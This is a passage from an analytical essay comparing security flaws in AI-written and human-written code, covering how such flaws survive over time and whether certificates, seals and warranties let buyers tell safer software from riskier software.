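Schreiber and Tippe were among the first to scan AI-written code from real projects on a large scale. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for comments crediting ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or Tabnine. They removed duplicates, documents and files in unsuitable languages, then scanned the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's own scanner. Of 7,117 files, 861 (12.1%) had at least one alert matching a type on MITRE's list of weaknesses.

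That figure also depends on what counts as a flaw. CodeQL raised alerts on 46% of the files, but most were recommendations about things like unused variables. Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files for comparison, so 12.1% could be better or worse than the rate for human-written code.

Their comparison between tools is less reliable, because the reported flaw rates don't match their totals. They report one flaw per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, and suggest that teams concerned about security might prefer Copilot for Python. But their totals for Copilot are 238 flaws in 38,697 lines, or one per 163 lines. The same calculation gives one per 229 lines for ChatGPT, so Copilot comes out worse. The count of affected files does not have this problem.

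Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with human-written code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched projects up to the end of 2025 for comments crediting any of 11 AI tools, then worked out which function or file each comment referred to. When they checked samples by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files appeared to be AI-written.

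For each piece of AI-written code, they looked for up to two human-written pieces of similar length in the same project and language, from a nearby folder. They took these pieces from before the project's first change with a visible AI label, to keep unlabelled AI code out of the human group. They also searched only periods when the project had stopped growing quickly, since early code is often rough. They found human matches for about 36,900 functions and similar units, and 7,500 whole files.

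CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52.

The overall gap is partly a matter of tidiness. Unused or ineffective code accounted for 51.0% of the warnings about human code and 44.6% of those about AI-written code. Without those warnings, the densities would fall to roughly 6.6 for human code and 5.6 for AI-written code, and the advantage of AI-written code would shrink from 26% to about 16%. Mao and colleagues also found that AI-written files contain more comments. If comment lines count towards the total, they lower the density without making the code any safer.

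The near-equality on high-risk alerts also hides differences between languages. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts per line than human-written code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. The laboratory results were nearly the opposite. There, AI did worst in Python and Java, and in C it had fewer high-severity findings than people did.

AI-written code does worse in some counts of working code. *VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for a security check on AI-written code, cites a measurement by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. That figure covers issues of every kind, so it is weak evidence about security in particular.

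### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The most important difference is probably that a developer works on the model's code before it enters the project. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers review the model's suggestions, ask for changes and fit the result to the surrounding code, so their study measured the joint work of developer and model. A moderately careful programmer who reads the code before accepting it would remove some of the most common laboratory flaws. Two that can be deleted in a minute, writing sensitive information to log files and leaving debugging code switched on, made up 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's security findings in Java.

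If this explanation is right, the reassuring result applies only where somebody reads the code, so it would not apply to vibe coding. It may also weaken as agents make larger changes with less supervision. Mao and colleagues found that changes containing AI-written code were smaller than purely human ones and less likely to fall within 30 days before a release (62% against 69%). They read this as a sign that developers avoid AI when stability matters most. Developers may also have given AI the easier work, which would make its code look better even after matching for length and folder.

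Both studies of real projects also depend on developers who chose to write a comment crediting an AI tool. Schreiber and Tippe say that such people may be students or less experienced programmers, or may work on projects with unusually strict documentation, so the bias could make AI-written code look either worse or better than it is. The comments mostly credit ChatGPT and similar general-purpose assistants, which suggests that people copied code from a chat window rather than having an agent edit the project directly.

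The evidence on both sides is dated. Schreiber and Tippe's files date from 2024 or earlier, and the laboratory comparison relies mainly on models from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than those models on general faults, but its code still had more security findings than human code, so the models' age explains only part of the difference between AI and human code.

The human code also differs between studies. In the laboratory comparison, the human functions came from established projects, where other programmers may have spent years correcting them, while the model had one attempt and saw only a description. Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code with older code from the same project, and the older code had probably had time to accumulate unused variables.

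All of these counts are limited because pattern scanners are poor at finding design flaws. Two entries on the Georgia Tech SSLab list concern OpenClaw, an AI assistant program that people can connect to their chat services. In one, the program checked users against a list of people allowed to give it commands, but it matched them by names that users could choose for themselves, so anyone could get in by adopting a permitted name. In the other, leaving the list empty let everybody in instead of nobody. Each line of such code can look ordinary, and a scanner has no information about whom the owner meant to admit.

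The flaws that scanners miss can distort the comparison if AI and people make different kinds of mistake. Improta and colleagues argue that a scanner's false alarms affect all authors equally and so cancel out. The same would have to be true of missed flaws, and there is no strong reason to believe it is. Suppose a scanner catches one in ten of the serious flaws in human code but only one in twenty of those in AI-written code. Then 0.5 alerts per thousand lines in each would mean 5 real flaws per thousand lines in the human code and 10 in the AI-written code. Six scanners failed almost completely in *Broken by Default*, so it is risky to assume that code with equal alerts is equally safe.

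The available evidence suggests that unreviewed AI-written code has more security flaws than comparable human code in Python, and probably in some other languages. The difference in detectable flaws seems small for AI-written code that a developer has reviewed and accepted. It is still unclear whether AI-written and human-written code differ in design flaws.

### Equal density, three times the code

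The number of new flaws is the flaw density (flaws per line) multiplied by the number of lines written, and AI may affect the number of lines far more than the density.

Suppose a team used to write 100,000 lines a year by hand and now accepts 300,000 lines from AI tools. The densities that Mao and colleagues measured give the following totals:

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines a year | 100,000 | 300,000 |
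| All alerts per 1,000 lines | 13.56 | 10.04 |
| All alerts a year | 1,356 | 3,012 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.52 | 0.514 |
| High-risk alerts a year | 52 | 154 |

The team adds about three times as many high-risk alerts, because its output has tripled and the density of those alerts is nearly unchanged. Its total alerts more than double, even though their density has fallen. To keep high-risk alerts at the old level, their density would have to fall by two-thirds, to about 0.17. At the measured densities, total alerts rise if output grows by more than about 35%, and high-risk alerts rise if it grows by just over 1%.

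The effect on buyers depends on where the extra lines go. If the team makes three products instead of one, each customer faces about the same risk, but reviewers and outside researchers have three times as much to inspect. If the same product becomes three times as long, each customer's risk triples. Some of that added risk may be a fair exchange for features customers want, but some may come from padding that does nothing for them.

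There is little direct evidence on how much output has grown. Veracode says that AI now generates roughly half of all committed code, meaning code that developers have saved into a project. AI could have reached that share by doubling the total or by replacing half of what people used to write. The tripling in the example is an assumption, though some individual projects have grown much faster than that.

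Length also affects the share of sound programs, the key quantity in the lemons model. Suppose serious flaws occur at random, at about 0.5 per thousand lines. A program of 1,000 lines then has about a 60% chance of containing none, and a program of 10,000 lines has less than a 1% chance. At the densities Mao and colleagues found, switching from a human author to an AI changes the 60% figure by less than half a percentage point. Real flaws cluster, so more long programs will be clean than this suggests, and some high-risk alerts are false alarms. Even so, if AI makes programs longer, the share of sound programs on the market could fall even if the typical line is no worse.

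### Counting the flaws that became public

The Vibe Security Radar avoids the uncertainty about scanners by starting from confirmed vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab went through 46,831 security advisories, public notices that describe a flaw in a particular product. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code and rated 43 of them as high or critical in severity.

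The researchers start from the change that fixed a flaw and use the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. They then check that earlier change for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author listing or a bot's email address. Finally, they use a language model to check whether the AI-written lines caused the vulnerability.

Each step of the method loses cases. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix the researchers could trace, so about 35,600 were excluded at the first step. If AI-linked flaws were equally common among those, the count would be about 325 instead of 78. The method also needs a public history of changes, which most commercial products lack.

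The count probably misses even more cases because of missing labels. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and seems to have been largely vibe-coded, but that most traces of AI are gone. The laboratory could confidently confirm only about 20 of those cases. OpenClaw may be an extreme example, but it shows why Zhao describes the count as a lower bound and warns against treating it as a ratio. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but AI-written code also caused an unknown number of the remaining advisories.

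The list can mislead about individual tools for the same reason. Eight of the ten most recent entries in March named Claude Code, but a tool that signs its changes will appear more often than one that leaves no trace, even if its code is no worse. A flaw can also be wrongly attributed to a tool, since the tool's name on a change does not prove that it wrote the faulty line, as the dispute over Snowflake's code showed.

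InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise could reflect worse code, more code, more people looking for flaws, or more tools that label the code they write. To tell which, the laboratory would need to know how many lines of AI-written code were in use each month, but its records cover only code that someone has already repaired.

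## Tracking the flaws: how many are removed and how many pile up

Buyers are exposed to the flaws that remain in their software. The number of these flaws depends on how fast new ones appear and how fast people remove them, but counts of flaws in new code measure only the first.

### Two ways a stock of flaws can behave

In the earlier example, a project gained 100 flaws a month, and its developers removed 10% of the existing flaws each month. The total levelled off at 1,000, where the developers removed as many flaws each month as the project gained.

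If the developers immediately fix 80 of each month's 100 flaws and never fix the other 20, they look far more diligent, but the number of unfixed flaws grows by 20 a month without limit.

| Time since start | 10% of the stock removed each month | 80% fixed at once, 20% never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 718 | 240 |
| 2 years | 920 | 480 |
| 50 months | 995 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 2,400 |

The second project has fewer flaws for the first four years, so we can't tell which case applies from the total in a young body of code. We can't tell from a rising total either, because the total rises early on in both cases and again whenever people write more code.

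A researcher can tell whether developers remove flaws steadily or fix most of them immediately and ignore the rest by measuring how many flaws survive to each age. If developers remove 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 73% survive to three months, 39% to nine months and 28% to a year. If they fix 80% immediately and ignore the rest, 20% survive at every age. The researcher needs the dates when each flaw entered and left the software.

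Some flaws will still be there when the study ends, and the Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to account for them. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies it to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Suppose developers remove 80 of 100 flaws in the first month, so survival, the estimated share of flaws still present, is 20%. Eight of the remaining 20 are too new to have a second month on record, so the method leaves them out of that month's calculation without counting them as fixed. If developers remove one of the other 12 in the second month, survival falls to 20% × 11/12, or about 18%.

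In practice, developers may remove the neglected flaws very slowly. If they removed 1% of them a month, their number would eventually level off at 2,000. After two years it would be about 430, compared with 480 if they removed none, so it would take many years of data to tell the two cases apart.

### What happened to the flaws in AI-written changes

Liu and colleagues made the largest attempt to track flaws in AI-written code. They collected 302,579 changes signed by five AI tools in 6,299 public projects. They scanned the affected files before and after each change, and counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and on a line the change had touched. The changes introduced 484,366 issues in total. More than 90% of the changes introduced none, and the rest averaged 17.5 each.

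They then scanned the latest version of each project and looked for the same issue in similar surrounding code. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The table compares their results by age with the two models' predictions, which use the middle of each age band, and 12 months for the oldest.

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present | Predicted: 10% removed each month | Predicted: 80% at once, 20% never |
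|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% | 85% | 20% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% | 62% | 20% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% | 45% | 20% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% | 28% | 20% |

The results look much more like the second model. Developers seem to remove most issues either within three months or not for a long time. In Stirling-PDF, a popular public project, a maintainer deleted an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in another project, which can leave a program waiting forever if the server does not answer. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

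However, the four age groups contain different issues. Older issues came from older tools, and perhaps from different kinds of project. The survival rate rises from 21% to 28% and then falls to 19%. It could not rise if the same set of issues were ageing, so differences between the groups must account for some of the pattern. The oldest group is also less than 5% of the total. A Kaplan–Meier curve that followed each issue from its first day would be better evidence.

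The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Nearly four-fifths of the surviving issues were less than six months old, so most of the growth came from the surge in AI-written code. This makes the rise weaker evidence of accumulation than it looks.

AI tools also remove flaws, including ones that people wrote. The AI-written changes fixed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). But they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. Since they introduced 22,687, people would have to find and fix roughly 7,500 to keep the total from growing. The 22.7% survival rate is weak evidence of whether they do, because most of the issues are code smells.

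### How far the tracking can be trusted

Two of the researchers checked by hand whether the program had correctly classified 99 issues as surviving or removed. It was right 84.8% of the time. Based on the error rates they report, it missed 9 of 48 surviving issues and wrongly marked 6 of 51 removed issues as surviving.

If the same error rates held across the whole dataset, the true survival rate would be about 16%, because removed issues far outnumber surviving ones and even a small share of them wrongly marked as surviving adds many false survivors. This correction is rough because the sample was not typical. The program marked 45 of the 99 sampled issues as surviving, twice the share in the full data. One possible reason is that a few changes contained hundreds of issues each that were later deleted in bulk, which lowers the overall rate. Steady removal predicts 85% survival for the youngest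 issues, and errors of this size could not reduce that to 21%.

The method may overstate how much repair took place, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved when someone deletes or completely rewrites the file. This works for measuring users' exposure, since deleted code can't harm them, but it doesn't show that anyone noticed the flaw. They also collected changes from every branch of a project, including side copies used for experiments. If a developer abandoned a branch, or cleaned it up before adding it to the main version, its issues may count as quickly removed even though users never received them.

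### Is human-written code any different?

Liu and colleagues deliberately did not compare AI-written code with human code. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a human baseline would be unreliable and could be misleading. Without that comparison, their 22.7% figure is not evidence that flaws last longer in AI-written code than in human code.

Research from before the AI boom shows that flaws in human-written code last too. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta, 2020) followed 133,670 scanner findings in 31 open-source systems and two commercial ones. Findings that survived past a certain age tended to stay much longer, the same broad pattern as in AI-written code. The paper also cites an earlier result that developers never removed 80% of code smells. That earlier work defined code smells differently and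 covered much longer project histories, so the figure doesn't show that AI-written code is cleaner.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, directly compared AI-written and human-written code, but they tracked lines rather than flaws. They followed every line added to 182 public projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until someone changed or deleted it. Developers changed AI-written lines about as fast as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11% higher, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 45% higher. The reasons for the changes differed more, with bug fixes altering 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines within 180 days.

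More fixes could mean more bugs or more thorough searching. If people found the same share of bugs in both kinds of code, AI-written code would have started with roughly 50% more bugs, and about 50% more would remain. Xia and Miller also found that AI-written changes added high-severity security findings at 1.5 times the human rate per line, which conflicts with the nearly equal rates that Mao and colleagues measured. Both kinds of code received fixes fastest in the first few weeks, and after that the gap between them stayed about the same. Either the extra bugs in AI-written code were mostly gone by then, or people had stopped looking.

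The bug-fix result depends on knowing why each change was made. Xia and Miller sorted changes mainly with rules based on file types and keywords, and used a language model for unclear cases. One of the two researchers checked 100 changes by hand and found very close agreement. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the analysis on their own data and found that the result depended on how changes were sorted. In their tests, language models agreed with human judges about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules agreed with them much less.

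How much code appears to change also depends on whether researchers count lines or contributions. *Will It Survive?*, an earlier paper by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), gives the example of a project with 100 human contributions. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. In that project, 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the contributions did. In the paper's own data, developers changed AI-written code later than human code when each contribution counted equally, but there was no significant difference when each line counted equally.

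It is unclear whether code that survives for a long time has fewer hidden defects. Code may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it again.

Mao and colleagues followed whole changes rather than lines, again matching AI-written code with human code from the same project. After seven days there was little difference. After 30 and 90 days, the AI changes had been edited more often and by more people, and were slightly more likely to need a later change whose description included a word such as "fix" or "revert". A study that stopped after two weeks would probably have missed this gap, most of which came from a small number of changes that developers kept returning to.

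They also found that AI-involved code went 28 days on average before a second developer modified it, compared with 11 days for human code. Someone else would therefore take longer to come across a flaw that the first developer overlooked in AI-involved code.

### What happens when a project adopts an AI coding tool

Flaws in AI-written code could also affect the rest of a project, which a study of individual lines would miss. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 public projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. It dated adoption from a project's first Cursor settings file and measured how far each group departed from its earlier trend. Some projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used.

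Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. Scanner warnings rose by 30.3% on average and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, by 41.6%, and both increases lasted. If developers had been clearing the extra warnings at 10% a month, almost half of an early burst would have disappeared after six months.

The extra warnings came largely from Cursor helping people write more code, with about the usual number of warnings per line. Once He and colleagues accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but code complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

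Other studies only partly agree. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied projects that adopted agents that write whole contributions on their own. Among projects that already used an AI editor, lines added did not rise significantly, but complexity rose by 43%. The researchers caution that some of these projects had already begun to differ from the comparison group before adoption. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found that, among Java projects, adopters' code grew 12.8% faster than that of other projects, while the number of structural design problems hardly changed.

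How a team uses the tools may also matter. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), warnings rose by 14% in projects with well-developed written instructions for their AI tools, and by 24% in projects with only basic ones. Warnings in the two groups were already following different trends before adoption, so the instructions may not be the cause. Xia and Miller found that where developers merged more code without review, AI-written lines needed changing sooner relative to human-written ones, but the estimate was barely statistically significant.

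### Messy code slows its producer

He et al. also found that poor code slows later work. Projects with more warnings or greater complexity added fewer lines the following month. The researchers report that doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5% and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%, but their coefficients imply about 39% and 33%.

Based on those coefficients, the 30% rise in warnings would reduce a project's later output by about 14%, and the rise in complexity would reduce it by about 22%. These effects overlap, so they can't be added. Neither is large enough to explain why the initial speedup disappeared. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the speedup, and think that many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

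Still, a 14% loss of output gives a software maker a reason to clean up, even if no customer ever knows about the mess.

The same pressure is much weaker for security holes. A line of code that pastes a user's text into a database command doesn't slow down the next programmer, and may be shorter and easier to read than the safe version. The harm comes later, when an attacker uses the hole, and it falls mostly on customers and the people whose data the customers hold.

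Suppose a security hole has a one in ten chance of leading to a break-in that would cost the seller $50,000 and everyone else $1 million. Fixing the hole is worth up to $105,000 overall, but only $5,000 to the seller. If the fix costs $20,000, a seller who cares only about money will leave the hole open. If the same $1,050,000 loss fell entirely on the seller, as time wasted on messy code, the seller would pay for the fix.

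The evidence on which flaws people remove only partly supports this. Zabardast and colleagues found that developers removed bugs, which disrupt their own product, faster than vulnerabilities. Flaws also disappeared faster from the two commercial systems than from the open-source ones. That would fit with paying customers adding pressure, although two companies that volunteered are a small sample. But code smells also persisted, even though they burden the producer. Developers may not notice a small daily loss, or may think a clean-up would take more work than it saves.

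A flaw in one software library can spread to the libraries that depend on it. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examined vulnerabilities in Maven, the main public collection of Java libraries, where one library often depends on many others. When a vulnerability became public, it usually still affected more than half of the libraries that depended on the flawed one. Those libraries then tended either to remove it quickly or to keep it for a long time. Only 9% of vulnerabilities ever disappeared from the latest versions of all dependent libraries. These were real vulnerabilities, mostly from before AI coding tools were common, and their removal was as uneven as in the second model.

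Vulnerabilities in AI-written code may be somewhat easier to attack remotely. *AI Code in the Wild* found that 86.8% of the vulnerabilities attributed to AI could be exploited over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to people. The paper relies on software that guesses whether AI wrote a piece of code, so errors in those guesses could explain the gap.

### The flaws that nobody has counted

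Apart from the Maven study, nearly all of these figures describe flaws that scanners can detect or that someone has already fixed. The scanners in *Broken by Default* missed many flaws, so the number of hidden defects in AI-written code is still unmeasured.

The stock of hidden flaws probably shrinks more slowly than the visible stock. Many developers run the same kinds of scanner that researchers use, which alert them to visible flaws. The change that removed the unused variable from Stirling-PDF, for instance, was labeled a fix for a scanner alert. A flaw that raises no alert may stay until an attacker or a paid researcher finds it. If nobody is looking, close to 100% of hidden flaws could survive, and the stock would grow almost as fast as new ones arrived.

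GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that vulnerabilities in public code typically went undetected for 218 weeks, a little over four years, before someone disclosed them. GitHub warns that its method probably overstates the delay, because it counts from the earliest version that might have been affected. At that pace, a typical vulnerability that an AI tool introduced in mid-2025 would be disclosed in late 2029. Cheap AI tools for finding flaws may shorten the wait, but until those vulnerabilities are found, a low count of known vulnerabilities in AI-written code is weak evidence that the code is safe.

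## Can buyers tell safer software from riskier software before they pay?

A company choosing a booking system this month can't wait four years to see which product had hidden defects, so it has to judge by what sellers show it, such as a certificate, a warranty, a label or a statement about how they wrote the code. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. A signal helps buyers only if careless sellers find it harder to give than careful ones do.

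### What makes a signal informative

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, expressed the test as a probability. Let P(t) be the share of sellers a buyer believes to be trustworthy, and *s* a seal that some of them display. A buyer who sees the seal and reasons correctly changes that belief to

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)].

The result is higher than P(t) only if P(s | t) is greater than P(s | not t), that is, if trustworthy sellers display the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. If both display it equally often, the buyer learns nothing from it.

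Sellers choose whether to seek a certificate, so its effect depends on what it costs each kind of seller. In the earlier example, a sound program is worth 120 and costs 90 to make, while a flawed one is worth 50 and costs 40. If buyers trust the certificate, a careful seller who gets one earns 30 minus the auditor's fee, and a careless seller who gets one earns 80 minus the same fee. Raising the fee reduces both profits equally, so only a stricter auditor can favour the careful seller. To deter careless sellers, the auditor has to fail more than 71% of them, the same catch rate that a buyer's own tool would need.

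A warranty can help buyers tell careful sellers from careless ones without an auditor. Suppose sellers promise to pay an amount *W* if attackers break in through their program, which happens to 5% of sound programs and 40% of flawed ones. On average, the promise costs a careful seller 0.05*W* and a careless one 0.4*W*. A careless seller gains 70 by passing for careful, so it has no reason to make the promise once *W* exceeds 175. If buyers pay nothing extra for the payout itself, a careful seller earns more with the warranty than the 10 it could make from openly flawed software, provided *W* is below 400.

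The minimum payout needed to deter careless sellers depends on how often customers notice a break-in and prove its cause. If they do so only one time in four, it rises to 700, nearly six times the price of the program.

### What a certificate covers

*No Silver Bullet* (2025) draws on interviews at small and medium-sized Danish companies that supply software to other businesses. Some of their clients require a certificate before signing. Others negotiate and accept an alternative, such as the report of a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. Some companies send reports from scanning tools, which rate security on a colour scale and give results immediately. But a careless seller can get such a report just as quickly, and the scanners miss so many flaws that a good rating is weak evidence of security.

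Software buyers often request an American certificate called SOC 2, a report by an independent accounting firm. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the accountants examine whether a company's controls over customer data are suitably designed and work as intended. A control might be a rule that a second person must approve every change to the code. An accountant could confirm that the company follows this rule without reading the code, and so could miss a security flaw such as a line that pastes a user's text into a database command.

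The company under examination also chooses and pays the examiner. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties*, cite Anderson's remark that vendors in an older scheme for evaluating computer systems looked for whichever evaluator would give them "the easiest ride". For SOC 2, dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence automatically. Some refer their customers to accounting firms, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. One auditor told the *Journal of Accountancy* that any five reports from such a source can be identical apart from the client's logo.

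In March 2026, an anonymous article, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), accused Delve, one of these tool companies, of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve denied the accusations and had claimed more than 1,000 customers. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors, and none of the 259 reports that covered a period of time recorded a security incident. The matching text is stronger evidence than the lack of incidents, since a small company may go months without noticing one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing legal claims.

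The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has since told the reviewers who check accounting firms' work to look for this. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that when reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five of a firm's reports. Engagements with identical risk assessments and test procedures count as failing professional standards. This should catch crude templates, but a firm could defeat a comparison of wording by having a language model rewrite each report. The effectiveness of these reviews therefore depends largely on whether reviewers also check that the testing took place.

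### Are certified sellers safer?

Edelman applied his test to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. He used automated checks by SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, to see which of about half a million popular sites sent junk mail, offered unwanted advertising software or behaved badly in other ways. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, so a buyer should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The gap was smaller but still significant among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the checks.

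TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that its process was rigorous and that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification. That rate could reflect strict or lax screening, depending on how many bad sites applied. Edelman also reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, required a more detailed evaluation. Only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy, but there were too few sites for the difference from uncertified ones to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and issued 631 of these privacy seals before closing the programme to new applicants. A certifier that earns a fee for each approval has little short-term reason to be strict, and strictness also limited how many sites BBBOnLine could handle.

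Website security seals are closer to the software buyer's problem than seals for honest conduct, because a security company awards them after scanning a site for vulnerabilities. In 2014, *Clubbing Seals*, by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, tested eight seal providers on an online shop built with 12 known flaws. Two providers found none of the flaws, and the best found five of the 11 it was tested on. Only four providers detected a textbook SQL injection.

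The researchers also compared 2,238 sites that had seals with sites of the same type and similar popularity that did not. The sites with seals did better on one of nine security practices and worse on two, with no significant difference on the other six. Nine site owners let the researchers try to break in for up to one working day each, and seven of the sites had severe flaws. At another shop, the researchers found a weakness before testing began, when an apostrophe in their message asking for permission caused a database error.

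Most of these seals become invisible when a site fails a scan and does not fix the problem in time. A shopper cannot tell such a site from one that never had a seal, but an attacker who checks the seals automatically every day can see which sites have just failed.

Online shops that take card payments face a requirement that sounds stricter, because the card industry makes them pass regular security scans. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) had a test shop scanned by six services that charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shops with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. If nearly every shop can get the certificate, safe or not, having it reveals almost nothing about a shop's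 security.

The best evidence in favour of certificates comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories examine security products. Certification can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched 5,356 certificates to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. It found no significant link between a product's assurance level and its number of vulnerabilities, but products with higher levels tended to have less severe ones. The rank correlation between assurance level and severity was −0.28, where −1 would mean that stricter evaluation always went with lower severity. Stricter requirements for testing and vulnerability assessment showed similar links.

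This association is modest, and the evaluation may not be its cause. Products certified at high levels are of different kinds from those certified at low levels, and researchers may search some of them harder for vulnerabilities. The certificate also applies to one fixed configuration. Of the vulnerabilities that affected certified products, 59% became public after certification. When AI tools change a product every day, the version on sale will soon differ from the one the laboratory examined.

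### Warranties that exclude the hidden flaw

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) identified 14 vendors of security products and services that had promised to pay customers after an attack. The first was WhiteHat Security, which offered in 2014 to refund a hacked customer's fees and cover the first $250,000 of the customer's costs. By 2023 some payout limits had reached $5 million.

Woods tested whether better vendors offer warranties by collecting 13,600 buyer ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others 4.46. Signalling theory predicts a difference in this direction, and Woods reports that it is statistically significant. But the comparison is really between five products and 26, because ratings of the same product are not independent. Buyers also rate things like customer service, and Woods acknowledges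 that they have difficulty judging how well a product stops attacks even after installing it.

The contracts are less encouraging. Of the 15 warranties Woods and Moore analysed, ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five paid for some consequences of an attack, but none covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties, such as customers whose data the attackers took. Most required the buyer to meet conditions such as maintaining the product properly, often without defining them. One back-up provider excluded breaches involving weak or stolen passwords.

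The warranty most relevant to AI-written code came from a firm that reviews customers' source code. It offered up to $5 million, but only for attacks through publicly known vulnerabilities, defined by the CVE catalogue and a list of 122 flaws. The warranty did not cover hidden defects that nobody had catalogued. Woods and Moore consider this exclusion reasonable because it protects the firm from paying for flaws it could not have anticipated. They also see some value in exclusions generally, because vendors must then admit what their products can't do.

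Exclusions weaken the signal, however, because a warranty separates good vendors from bad ones only if bad ones have to pay out. According to the cyber-insurer Coalition, CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the security company had not paid any claims in the four years since it announced its warranty. That could mean the product was excellent or the terms were narrow. If the terms were narrow enough, a much worse vendor might have been able to afford the same promise. Coalition sells an alternative to these warranties and employed Woods when he wrote his 2023 paper, but the figure comes from CrowdStrike itself.

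Woods found no such warranty on any software outside the security industry. One obstacle is that an attack usually passes through several products, and investigators often disagree about which was to blame. Unreviewed AI-written code may add another obstacle, because its sellers don't know how risky it is. Sellers in the worked example knew whether their programs had a 5% or a 40% chance of a break-in, but a vibe coder who offered a warranty would have no idea what it might cost.

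### Labels for ordinary shoppers

Consumers seem to reward a label whether or not it is informative. Edelman cites a finding from price-comparison sites that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Most of the seal providers that Van Goethem and colleagues examined advertise testimonials from clients who say their sales rose, typically by 5% to 20%. Clients who saw no increase are unlikely to be quoted, so those figures are probably too high.

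If customers learned quickly, they would stop trusting a worthless label and sellers would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that many learn slowly, so later, worse members benefit from the reputation of a label's good early members. He counts all 28 sites that TRUSTe certified as of January 1998 as trustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554 certified sites, and he counts 3.4% of them as untrustworthy. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

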